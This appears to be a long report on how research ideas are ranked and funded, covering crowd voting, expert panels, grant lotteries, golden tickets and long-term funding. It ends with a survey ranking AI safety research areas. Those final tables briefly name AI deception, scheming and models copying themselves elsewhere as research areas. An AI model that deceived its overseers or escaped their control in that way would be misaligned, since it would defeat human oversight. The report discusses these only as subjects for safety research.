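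The reply is fair about the published tables, which, unlike an NIH percentile, show the score for each criterion. A funder looking for long shots could therefore ignore the overall ranking and sort by potential impact alone. But stating a preference for risk doesn't change the formula, which still averages the same five scores, and many readers will look only at the top ten. Organisers could help them by also asking each expert how many deaths an idea would prevent if everything went right.

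## What online crowds pick when they rate ideas

The James Lind Alliance and CHNRI control who scores the questions. Many companies and some governments instead run websites where anyone can post and rate ideas. Riedl, Blohm and colleagues (2010), in *Rating Scales for Collective Intelligence in Innovation Communities*, mention sites run by Dell and Starbucks that each gathered far more than 10,000 suggestions. Staff can't study that many closely, so the votes largely determine which ideas they read.

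### How websites turn votes into scores

The simplest sites count up-votes, sometimes minus down-votes. The total depends on how many people saw an idea as well as what share of them liked it. An idea that 1,000 people see and 10% vote for gets 100 votes, which beats the 60 votes for an idea that 100 people see and 60% vote for. Averaging ratings from one to five stars removes that problem, but a rater can still give every idea four stars.

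Asking people to choose between two ideas forces them to set priorities. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes All Our Ideas, a free website that Salganik and Levy built for this purpose. It shows a voter two ideas chosen largely at random. The voter picks one or clicks "I can't decide", and another pair appears. Voters can stop at any time, and they can add their own ideas, which join the pool if the organiser approves them. Salganik and Levy call this a wiki survey because, as with Wikipedia, participants write part of the content.

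The website calculates an idea's score from its wins and losses:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

An idea's score is its percentage of wins after adding one win and one loss to its record. A new idea therefore starts at 50, one with 3 wins and 1 loss scores 67, and one with 30 wins and 10 losses scores 74. The added win and loss keep the score near 50 until there are enough votes to move it. But a win over a weak idea counts as much as a win over a strong one, and someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once.

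Salganik and Levy's fuller method corrects both faults. It estimates how much each person values each idea, using other people's votes to fill in the pairs that a person never saw. If a person values idea i at θᵢ and idea k at θₖ, the chance that they choose i is

Φ(θᵢ − θₖ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Equal values give a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 gives 84%. An idea's score is this chance averaged over all the people and all the rival ideas, so a score of 70 means that the idea would win 70% of the time against a random rival before a random voter. In the two surveys that Salganik and Levy analysed, the simple and the fuller scores had a correlation of about 0.95.

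Both scores count how often an idea wins but not by how much, which puts long shots at a disadvantage. Suppose one voter in five thinks an idea is far better than anything else on the list and always picks it, while the other four pick it 40% of the time. Its score is (100 + 4 × 40) / 5 = 52, about the same as an average idea's.

*Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) raises the separate objection that pairwise comparisons suit a question poorly when the options don't compete and people could reasonably rate several of them equally. This matters less to a funder, because the options must compete for its budget.

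An idea market works like a prediction market, but participants use play money to buy contracts in the ideas they expect to win. Because nobody will know soon whether an untested idea is good, organisers pay traders according to the market's own prices or the verdict of an expert panel. In *Rate or Trade?*, Blohm, Riedl and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that traders may then bet on what the experts will say instead of on the ideas.

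### Crowds compared with experts

Both groups of researchers tested the voting methods on 24 ideas for improving business software from the German company SAP. They chose a third that experts had rated high, a third rated medium and a third rated low.

In Riedl and colleagues' experiment, 313 people, mostly students on information-systems courses, each rated all 24 ideas using one of three methods. The researchers measured success by agreement with a jury of seven professors and SAP specialists.

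| Method | Raters | Correlation with the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or thumbs down | 94 | 0.04 |
| One to five stars | 103 | 0.08 |
| One to five on each of novelty, value, feasibility and elaboration | 116 | 0.62 |

Riedl and colleagues describe the results of the simple scales as close to random, but the thumbs and star ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with each other, which two separate groups of people could hardly have produced by accident. It seems more likely, as the researchers also suggest, that the simple scales measured how popular an idea was and the four-part scale measured quality as the experts understood it. If so, adding voters would only have made the measure of popularity more precise.

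The experts had judged the ideas on the same four qualities, so some of the agreement may come from asking both groups the same questions. With only 24 ideas, the estimates are also rough. A true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8 could have produced the 0.62, and Blohm and colleagues later reported 0.47 for this experiment. Raters who knew more about SAP were no more accurate, though nearly everyone in the sample had some relevant training.

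Blohm and colleagues then randomly assigned 120 people to use either the four-part scale or an idea market for two weeks. Each trader began with 5,000 units of play money and could bet for or against an idea being among the best five. A correct contract paid 100 units. The researchers again measured success by agreement with experts, this time using rankings from a jury of 11, a market among four experts, and focus groups of 28 professional SAP users.

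The researchers scored each participant on the eight best and eight worst ideas, adding points for correct judgments and subtracting them for wrong ones. Confident judgments counted up to three times as much.

| Average score | Eight best ideas | Eight worst ideas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 1.69 | 4.24 | 5.93 |
| Idea market | 1.01 | 1.31 | 2.31 |

A perfect total would have been 48, so individuals did badly with either method. The traders did worse even though they spent about an hour and a half longer on the website. They found the market harder to use, which accounts for part of the gap. Pooling everyone's judgments helped a great deal. On a simpler count without the confidence weights, both crowds scored 5 out of 8 on the best ideas and 6 out of 8 on the worst, but other measures favoured the rating scale.

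People using the rating scale were much better at recognising the worst ideas than the best. Blohm and colleagues therefore advise organisers who want to shorten a list to ask the crowd to strike out the poor ideas, whereas most sites ask for the good ones. The advice is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because nobody using the scale was told to look for bad ideas.

### Crowds compared with sales and audiences

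Kornish and Ulrich measured the success of ideas by sales, a better yardstick than expert opinion. They studied Quirky, a company that held weekly contests for household products, developed the best entries and sold them in its online store. They took 160 products from the store and showed the inventors' original descriptions to people who didn't know the products. Consumers rated how likely they would be to buy each one, on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts in marketing and product development predicted how many units would sell, on a scale from 1 to 10. The American Marketing Association (AMA) describes the study in a digest.

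Kornish and Ulrich report in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* that products sold about 50% faster when consumers had rated the product ideas one standard deviation higher. Consumers predicted sales better than the experts did, and 20 consumers were enough for a reliable prediction. Accounts differ on how badly the experts did. The AMA digest describes their ratings as a reasonable guide to sales but a poor one to some other outcomes. In an interview with Morwood, a consultant who helps companies develop ideas, Kornish said that the experts disagreed with one another and their ratings were not predictive. The study used seven experts but about 100 consumers for each idea, so averaging over more ratings could explain part of the consumers' advantage.

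The study covers only ideas that Quirky had already chosen from more than 100 entries a week. It shows that consumers could rank those ideas, but not how many good products Quirky had turned down. The original idea also accounted for only part of a product's success. Kornish and Ulrich found that ratings of the raw idea predicted how much people wanted the finished design, which in turn predicted sales less strongly.

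Mollick and Nanda studied people who were spending their own money. They drew a random sample of theatre projects from Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for work they would like to see. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the sample was 120 projects that each tried to raise at least $10,000 between 2009 and 2012, compared in 20 sets of six. A national panel of theatre experts judged the same projects. Mollick and Nanda asked whether the crowd and the experts agreed, and how the funded projects turned out.

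Mollick and Nanda report in *Wisdom or Madness?* that the crowd and the experts largely agreed on which theatre projects to fund. When they disagreed, it was usually because the crowd was willing to fund a project that the experts would have rejected. Productions that only the crowd had backed did as well as productions that both groups liked, though the sample was small enough that a real difference could have gone unnoticed, and unfunded projects had no outcomes to compare. Still, the crowd seems to have funded some worthwhile projects that the experts would have missed. Mollick and Nanda think that crowds are most useful to funders in fields where the crowd will also use the result, as a theatre audience does.

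### What distorts the vote

On LEGO Ideas, anyone can propose a new LEGO set, and proposals pass through rounds of public selection. Linus Dahlander and colleagues studied what helped proposals win the crowd's support. According to ESMT Berlin, the business school where Dahlander works, the proposer's standing and the quality of the presentation mattered most at first. Later, voters responded to how popular the proposal already was and how fast its support was growing.

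This suggests how a small early advantage could last. A well-known designer attracts the first supporters, and later voters treat their support as a sign of quality. The study didn't test this explanation by experiment, and well-known designers may just make better sets. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a large vote total represents thousands of separate judgments.

Longer descriptions also attract higher ratings. Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, examined nine collections of product ideas and found that description length had an average correlation of 0.34 with how creative people thought an idea was, but only 0.14 with whether they would buy it. Experiments confirmed that the extra words caused some of the effect. Longer descriptions made ideas seem more complex, and readers took complexity for novelty. An organiser can easily remove most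 of this bias by asking for descriptions of the same length. Asking people whether they would use something, rather than whether it is creative, may also reduce it.

Copied opinion is harder to measure because voters who agree may have reached the same view independently. Blohm and colleagues cite research showing that online raters follow favourable opinions more than unfavourable ones. Lane and colleagues' grant reviewers did the opposite, moving further towards low scores than towards high ones. The setting may explain the difference, since reviewers look careless if they miss a flaw, whereas online raters risk nothing by up-voting a popular post.

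Copying can also help. In Blohm's market, traders who bought as the price rose were more often right about which ideas were best, perhaps because the price reflected what better-informed people knew. To limit copying, All Our Ideas shows results on a separate screen from the voting, although voters can still look at them.

*Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?* also points out that people who have entered a contest may vote down good ideas that compete with their own. Pairwise voting makes this laborious, because a voter shown random pairs from a pool of 269 ideas will see a particular idea only about once in every 135 votes.

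### From buyers to research questions

The strongest result in favour of crowds is that consumers predicted sales better than experts did, but that result depends on conditions that research mostly doesn't meet.

The consumers were a sample of the people who would decide the outcome. If 30% of all shoppers would buy a gadget, a random sample of 100 shoppers will usually give an estimate between 21% and 39%, and a sample of 400 will usually come within 5 points. The error shrinks because the question is about the shoppers themselves. Whether an antibody shrinks a tumour doesn't depend on what anyone would choose, so a larger crowd only gives a more exact measure of what people believe, including the errors they share.

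An apparent exception is DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment, in which online workers ranked the results as well as academics did. These workers were predicting the behavior of other online workers, so they could ask themselves what would make them press faster. That is much closer to predicting sales than to predicting chemistry.

Buyers can also judge a kitchen gadget from a paragraph because they know their own kitchens. Most people have nothing to compare with a new way to read neutrino signals, so they have to rely on cues such as the proposal's writing, its length or the proposer's name. These cues distort votes on products, and they would probably influence votes on research more.

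Sales add up across buyers, so a product that a million people like slightly can be a great success. Knowledge doesn't add up this way, because a method can work even if only one person in a thousand sees why it will. Voting can also favor crowded fields. In the interview with Morwood, Kornish said that ideas resembling many others in the same pool tended to get higher ratings. This suggests wide demand to a company, but to a research funder it may mean that many people are already working along the same lines, so one more grant would add little.

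Finally, a shop soon finds out whether its customers' ratings were right and can change its method if they weren't, while a research funder may wait ten years, by which time the raters will no longer be involved. People who vote online on which AI safety projects to fund face the same delay.

### Where a crowd still helps

A crowd can suggest ideas that the organisers would not have thought of. In October 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office used All Our Ideas to ask how to make the city greener, starting with 25 ideas of its own. Over four months 1,436 people cast 31,893 votes and suggested 464 more ideas. Staff approved 244 of these, leaving out those they considered unsuitable or repetitive. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from the public. In a similar OECD survey on education, participants supplied seven of the top ten.

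The public's ideas were worse on average than the officials', but there were many more of them and their quality varied more. Salganik and Levy explain that this combination makes a few very high scores likely. Suppose the officials' 25 ideas average 55 with a standard deviation of 8, and the public's 244 average 50 with a standard deviation of 12. If the scores follow bell curves, the best official idea should score about 71 and the best public one about 84. If the public's ideas varied no more than the officials', their best would score only about 72, so most of the public's lead in this example comes from the greater variation in quality.

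The voters were not a random sample of New Yorkers, so the scores show only what appealed to the people who took part. But some suggestions were useful whatever their scores. One participant proposed that ships in port plug into the electricity grid instead of running their engines. The Mayor's Office told Salganik and Levy that this idea was easy to overlook because it combined freight and energy policy, which different staff handled. A research funder could collect ideas from the public in the same way and have specialists judge whether they would work.

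Crowds can also judge need, as patients and clinicians do for the James Lind Alliance. Nurses who say whether they would have time to use a new test are a sample of the people whose behaviour will decide whether the research is useful, so the reasoning behind consumer panels applies again.

Screening out weak ideas is a more doubtful use of crowds. People recognise the worst ideas more easily than the best, but software can do some of the sorting. *Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?* tested models on 4,191 ideas from 21 company contests, counting an idea as good if the company's experts had chosen it. The best model discarded 44% of the ideas and lost 14% of the good ones, whereas discarding the same number at random would have lost 44% of them. A more cautious version discarded 21% of the ideas without losing any first-place winner.

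The most useful new predictor in that model was how much an idea's wording differed from that of the others in its contest, and unusual wording counted against an idea. This may be harmless in a contest for shampoo, but for a research funder it could remove the ideas most likely to be new. The 14% loss is also a count of ideas, so the loss in value could be much larger if a few projects produce most of the value. A crowd or a model can safely remove duplicates, entries that nobody can understand and questions that research has already answered. Removing ideas because they seem unlikely to work requires a forecast that neither has any special ability to make.

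## Funding rules that leave room for long shots

Even if neither panels nor crowds can reliably predict which untested ideas will succeed, a funder can change how it turns their opinions into grants. It can draw lots among good proposals, let one reviewer overrule the rest, have applicants judge one another, fund people for longer, or reward work after it is done. Lotteries and overruling votes change which proposals win money almost by definition. There is much less evidence that any of these rules changes what scientists discover, and the best of it concerns long-term funding for people.

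### A lottery in Austria

Under partial randomisation, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder draws lots to choose which of those get the money. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) does this in 1000 Ideas, a programme for basic research that looks too speculative for its ordinary grants. Winners get up to about €175,000 for two years. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which the fund commissioned, reports 107 grants from 1,135 applications between 2020 and 2025, a success rate of 9%.

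Applicants send an anonymous seven-page proposal. Two members of the fund's scientific board each score it from 1 to 5, based on its potential to transform a field and how well the applicant has thought through the method, the risks and what a failure would teach. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to an international jury, where two members review each one. Proposals with a lower average but scores more than two points apart go into a separate group, from which jury members may pick any they like. In one recent round of about 220 applications, 50 to 60 went directly to the jury and about ten went into the separate group.

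The jury then meets, recommends a few proposals for immediate funding and labels others "worthy of funding". The board draws about the same number of winners from the worthy group, using sealed letters. Winners never learn whether the jury chose them or they won the draw. Applicants who lose the draw may enter the same proposal in the next round, but other rejected applicants may not.

A random draw decides about half of the 20 or so grants in each round, and only after two sets of people have scored the proposals. A long shot that both board members gave a 3 is unlikely to reach the draw. An idea that one board member loved gets a second chance in the disputed group, but only if a jury member volunteers to read it.

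How much a funder loses by drawing lots depends on how many proposals enter the draw. Suppose there is money for one proposal in ten, and that scores and eventual value both follow bell curves. The table shows what share of the most valuable tenth of proposals would win a grant if the correlation between scores and value were 0.3 or 0.1.

| Who enters the draw | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.1 |
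|---|---|---|
| No draw, fund the top tenth by score | 22% | 13% |
| The top fifth | 19% | 13% |
| The top 60% | 13% | 11% |
| Everyone | 10% | 10% |

Drawing from the top fifth loses little in either case, and almost nothing if scores are as weak a guide as they were among the best-scoring NIH grants. Drawing from the top 60% loses most of the benefit the scores could have provided. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' errors are random. If reviewers underrate long shots as a group, a lottery may find more of the best ideas than the table shows, provided the long shots score high enough to enter the draw.

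### What the Austrian evaluation found

Vingre and colleagues asked applicants whether their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failing. Of those funded outright, 57% strongly agreed, compared with 46% of those who entered the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. This suggests that the jury didn't avoid risky ideas, but only 30 people were in the first group, and everyone answered after learning the funding decision.

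Vingre and colleagues also conclude that the lottery shifted funding towards people with more novel records. A fair draw can't favour them, because whoever picks a sealed letter doesn't know what is inside. Applicants in the draw were about 10 percentage points more likely to win for each standard deviation increase in the mix of fields their earlier papers cited, while those with highly cited papers were less likely to win. Few people entered the draw, so these differences are probably due to chance. The evaluators call the lottery results indicative.

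A lottery can only remove a preference that reviewers already have. Outside the draw, an applicant one standard deviation higher on the same measure was about 2 percentage points less likely to win, a fair amount when only 9% succeed. Past citations made almost no difference, as one would hope when reviewers don't know who wrote the proposals. Reviewers seem to have leaned slightly against people with unconventional records, even in a programme for unconventional ideas, although the measure is based on applicants' past papers, not their proposals.

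The evaluators compared the spread of citations after the funding decision with the spread among applicants for the fund's ordinary project grants. Citations are adjusted for field and year, and the table gives the standard deviation that remained after a statistical model removed predictable differences.

| | Funded | Not funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 Ideas applicants | 3.01 | 2.97 |
| Applicants for ordinary project grants | 2.45 | 2.52 |

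Anete Vingre, the study's lead author, argues in *Funding high-risk research* that a high-risk programme should produce the wider spread found among funded researchers. But rejected 1000 Ideas applicants had nearly as wide a spread, so most of the difference probably reflects who applies. The evaluators stress that only the gap among funded researchers is statistically significant, though it is only slightly larger than the gap among rejected applicants (0.56 against 0.45). The figures also cover everything the researchers published, not only papers from the grant.

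Average citations didn't clearly rise. The estimated gain over rejected applicants was 0.51, against an average of 1.58 across the whole sample. The uncertainty runs from a small loss to a gain of about 1.2, which is too wide to rule out an effect. Funded researchers began citing a wider mix of fields, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. This is the best sign that the money changed what people worked on, but most of the comparison group had been rejected on merit rather than in the draw, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

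Of the 56 awardees who answered the question, 21% said that a major approach or hypothesis had failed. Vingre's article puts the figure at around a quarter. Both figures understate the rate among finished projects, because 45% of the 56 were still working on theirs. Among the other 31, about 12 reported a failure, or nearly 40%. Some of these projects led to a new method or a better question, and one researcher called the work "a learning success but not a publishing success". The evaluators treat failures as evidence that the projects were truly risky. That is reasonable, but they have no failure rate for ordinary grants to compare, and a funder that picked projects badly would also see a high failure rate.

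Some projects succeeded. In one, switching off a single gene raised the survival of mice with cerebral malaria from 0% to 100%. Awardees reported €47.5 million in later grants, compared with the €16.3 million the fund had spent, although nobody knows how much of that they would have won anyway. Of the awardees, 56% said their project would not have happened without the programme, but only 37% of rejected applicants said they would drop the idea. Most of the others planned to try again or seek money elsewhere, sometimes by making the idea less risky.

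Board members said that anonymity makes it harder to judge whether a team can do the work, and in small Austrian fields they can sometimes guess who wrote a proposal. The lottery is less popular than the anonymity. Among applicants who had lost, 57% accepted the lottery for this programme, compared with 81% of winners, and about half of each group thought it raised the risk of funding poor projects. To limit the harm a failed project does to researchers, the fund won't pay for doctoral students, whose careers may depend on one project, and it requires leaders to already hold at least a half-time post.

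### Trials in New Zealand and Britain

A lottery makes it easier to measure the effect of funding than a ranking does, because the losers of a fair draw make an ideal comparison group. New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among short-listed proposals in 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of the applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

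The result is consistent with the grants cutting output by a third or raising it by more than a third. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called it inconclusive and a proof of concept, according to Oxford's health economics research centre (HERC). Judging by the width of the interval, a trial would need roughly 700 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in publications.

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, could reach that number in about one round. In 2022 it began awarding its small grants by lottery among all applications that pass a quality check. About 60% pass, and the latest round drew more than 1,100 applications, so about 660 would have entered the draw. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) says the trial will run until 2028,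 partly because the grants last up to two years and the research results aren't in yet.

The trial has already changed who applies. Before the lottery, the scheme attracted about 600 applications a round. In a 2025 conference paper, Thomas, Barnett and Emond compared it with two of the academy's fellowship schemes that kept their old rules, and found that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. According to the academy's figures, this group's share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, and its share of awards from 11% to 17%. Both shares rose by six points, so most of the change in awards seems to come from the larger pool of applicants rather than the draw itself. The larger pool also means more competition for the money.

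Lotteries don't seem to have made applicants put less work into their proposals. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020, cited by Vingre and colleagues) reports that 75% of the New Zealand applicants surveyed said the lottery hadn't changed the time they spent. But applicants have little reason to save effort when reviewers must still approve the proposal first.

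Neither trial tests whether a lottery picks better research than a ranking does. They can show only how a grant affects the people who win it. To compare the two rules, a funder would have to divide its proposals at random, choose winners by ranking in one half and by lottery in the other, and follow both groups of winners for years. No funder seems to have done this on a large scale.

### One reviewer's golden ticket

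A golden ticket can lift a proposal with one passionate supporter to the top of the list, so it goes much further than the small bonus for disagreement that the scientists in Carson and colleagues' study favoured.

Denmark's Villum Experiment has used tickets since it began in 2017. Its grants are one to two million Danish kroner for up to two years of work in the natural and technical sciences. The Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025) describes a panel of 21 scientists from outside Denmark who never meet or talk to each other. Three of them independently rate each anonymous proposal for originality, impact and fit with the programme. Each reviewer also has a ticket, a single decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. Staff and advisers look at the applicants' CVs only at the end, to disqualify anyone who fails a basic check.

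In *Villum Experiment*, the foundation describes a round in which 305 applications, about 44 per reviewer, competed for 51 grants. At most 21 of the winners could have owed their grants to a ticket. The real number must be smaller, because some reviewers will have used a ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway.

A ticket also helps only if the proposal reaches a reviewer who loves it. If one scientist in twenty would love an idea, the chance that at least one of three reviewers does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. That reviewer must then prefer it to the other 43 proposals in their pile. Assigning more reviewers to each proposal would raise the odds but give each reviewer more to read.

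*Wildcard in the review panel*, a guide from the European University Institute Library, explains the trade-off between having reviewers cast the vote before and after they discuss the proposals. After a discussion, reviewers know which proposals are safe and needn't waste a ticket on them, but they may be reluctant to back an idea that everyone else has just attacked. The Danish rule avoids that pressure by having them vote first, although some tickets are wasted. Lane and colleagues found that reviewers cut their scores after seeing lower ones, which suggests that voting first is worth the wasted tickets.

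There is little data on outcomes. For *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, Aarhus University researchers interviewed 24 winners, who said that the grants gave them more freedom and more scope for risk than ordinary funding. As winners, they had reason to like the scheme. In *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (2025), Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider analysed 2,041 applications and found a small gap in success rates between men and women, mostly in the life sciences. Because reviewers couldn't see who had applied, the researchers attribute the gap to differences in discipline and experience. They also describe funding as depending solely on the ranking of combined scores, which doesn't match the foundation's rule about decisive votes. An analysis of what the tickets achieved would have to separate grants funded by a decisive vote from those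 funded by score.

It would also take a long time. Suppose tickets add ten projects a round that would otherwise have lost, or 50 over five rounds. The funder would expect two or three major successes if each project had a 5% chance and one if each had a 2% chance, a difference that luck could easily hide.

### Applicants who review each other

Under distributed peer review, every applicant must score several of the other applications. If a hundred applicants read eight proposals each, every proposal gets eight reviews, compared with three at Villum or NIH, and the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. Applicants might mark down their rivals, but a funder can reduce this risk by splitting them into groups, so that each group scores another group's proposals and applicants compete only within their own group.

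Distributed review changes who scores proposals, but funders usually still average the scores, so by itself it does little for an idea that one reviewer loves and seven dislike. It might still help if working researchers judge new ideas better than managers do, as Berg found circus performers did with new acts. But those performers weren't competing with the people they judged, unlike applicants in distributed review.

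The method's best-known trial was at the European Southern Observatory, which tested it for allocating telescope time. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, found that applicants' rankings agreed with a conventional panel's about as well as panels agree with each other. This shows that a funder could save on panels without much change in the result, so the method is unlikely to help if the panels are choosing badly.

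Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has used the method in its grant-making. A team from the foundation, the Research on Research Institute and the University of Sheffield is responsible for evaluating it, according to Stafford's *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders*. The important questions here are which proposals applicants would fund that a panel wouldn't, and how those projects turn out. The public evidence so far covers neither.

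Distributed review also depends on giving applicants proposals they can understand. Stafford and a colleague tested software for this at a 2025 conference, where 25 reviewers wrote 1,323 reviews of 441 submissions. A language model compared each submission's title and abstract with the reviewers' keywords, and its match scores predicted how well suited the reviewers felt to review it. The researchers think the software might improve on matching by hand. Close matches may not be good for long shots, though, because the specialists nearest to a topic judged proposals most harshly in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment.

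### Paying people for longer

A funder can choose researchers instead of ideas and let them pick their own long shots. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) describes how the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appointed biomedical scientists for five years at a time. It typically renewed people at least once, and gave those it dropped two more years of money to wind down or find other support. NIH grants were shorter, tied to a described project, and harder to renew after a bad start.

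The three economists compared 73 investigators whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the second group to resemble the first. After their appointment, the investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment.

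People who take bigger risks can be expected to produce more hits and more flops. But the number of flops rose only about as fast as the number of papers, so the typical paper was no likelier to be a flop. Hits rose by a factor of 1.96 and papers by a factor of 1.39, so the typical paper was about 40% likelier to be a hit (1.96 / 1.39 = 1.41).

This is the strongest evidence that a funding rule changed what scientists discovered, but it has an important weakness. The institute chose its investigators, and its selectors may have spotted promise that publication records don't show. The appointment also came with prestige, generous money and freedom to change direction, so the study can't show how much the longer term contributed. The result may not apply to ordinary researchers, because both groups were already among the most successful young scientists in the country.

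Long grants alone may not be enough to encourage risky research. The European Research Council also gives generous grants for several years, yet Veugelers and colleagues found little sign that these led the winners to take more risks. The council asks for a project proposal, while the institute judged people mostly on their record, which may explain some of the difference.

In August 2026, the US National Science Foundation invited researchers to request up to five years of support for ambitious questions, and shorter grants for quick tests of new ideas. It plans structured experiments on proposal design, award length, review methods and speed, and is trying out ways to find unconventional proposals that consensus panels might pass over. If it assigns award lengths at random, it could separate the effect of a longer grant from the effect of choosing better researchers.

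### Rewarding results afterwards

Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom offer a theory of why people who review plans and people who review finished work reward different research. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it* (2021), they start from the idea that a study is valuable if it changes what other scientists believe. A simplified version measures the surprise in a result as

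surprise = log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability that the field gave to that result beforehand. Suppose the field thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, but one researcher, who has seen some odd data, thinks the chance is 70%. If the claim is true, the surprise is 3.32. If it is false, the surprise is only 0.15, since nearly everyone expected that. Reviewers who share the field's view expect 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 from the study. The researcher expects 0.7 × 3.32 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 2.37.

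When everybody puts the odds on a question at 50–50, either answer produces a surprise of 1. A panel that reads proposals will prefer this question to the unpopular claim, because it judges projects by its own beliefs. A researcher who expects to be judged on results will prefer the unpopular claim, because review after the work lets researchers bet on their own beliefs. Scientists who need both a grant and a publication have to find projects that satisfy both kinds of review, which rules out many of the boldest.

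The model explains why the reviewers in the earlier experiments could all have been sensible and still have rejected the work the applicants most wanted to do. It doesn't show that the applicants were right. If a claim really has a 10% chance of being true, the researcher has misjudged it and the panel saved money by rejecting the project. Rewarding surprising results also rewards errors, because a false result can be very surprising until somebody repeats the study.

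A larger problem is who pays when the research fails. Under a prize or a later grant, researchers have to find the money first and may end up with nothing. In *Rationalizing Risk Aversion in Science* (2024), Gross and Bergstrom add that a funder can't easily tell an unlucky long shot from a project that nobody worked hard on. If it rewards only success, researchers who need a steady income will choose safe projects that show they were working. Paying everyone regardless would leave it unable to encourage effort. Very large rewards for major discoveries could make long shots worth trying, but most researchers wouldn't accept the risk.

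Howard Hughes appointments are one compromise between rewarding past results and paying for work in advance. The institute chose scientists on their record, then funded their next attempt and tolerated early failure. That works for people who already have results to show. A newcomer with an unpopular idea still needs someone to pay for the first experiment. A small grant drawn by lot, or a ticket that lets one reviewer get a proposal funded, is a more plausible route.

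## How alignment agendas are ranked now

Alignment researchers haven't agreed on how to solve their problem, or on how to tell which approach is closest to solving it. Several groups have tried to rank the approaches with surveys, public votes and forecasts, but a few people at a few foundations decide where most of the money goes.

An alignment agenda is a research programme that pursues one way of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual catalogue of the field, sorts recent work into about 70 agendas. According to its *Methodology* (2025), the researchers in an agenda may share a method, an aim or just a leader.

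Agendas can differ greatly in what they require from a funder. Researchers who evaluate models for deception test whether a model misleads people or hides its abilities, and a small team can finish a useful test in months. In iterated distillation and amplification, a training method, people and AI assistants split a hard task into parts that are easy to check, train a stronger model on the combined answers, and use that model to help with harder tasks. Eliciting latent knowledge is the unsolved problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. For example, if an AI system guarding a vault detects that a thief has tampered with the cameras, its owners want it to tell them, even though the picture on their screen looks normal.

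### The 2025 expert survey

The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided research on AI reliability and security, including alignment, into 105 areas. They took most of the list from a 2024 review of open problems with language models and revised it after talking to about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written the papers cited as examples of each area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

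Each participant chose the categories they knew best and rated the areas within them. For importance, they said on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems, and putting the solutions into use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they said how far they agreed that about $10 million of extra money over two years would produce significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues then calculated

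promise = mean importance × mean tractability

The highest possible score is 25. The table shows the top ten areas.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
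| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 7 | Measuring systems of many AI agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Security of systems of many AI agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
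| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 | 4.25 | 18.06 | 4 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 4 |

Most of these areas involve measuring, forecasting or monitoring what AI systems do, and O'Brien and colleagues found that experts preferred such practical work to theory. Of the 53 participants, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or better on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a strong signal to funders, but the typical participant rated about ten areas within their own specialism, so most could be expected to find at least one worth funding.

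### Important but hard to advance

O'Brien and colleagues list separately nine areas that scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank for promise, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| How language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
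| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
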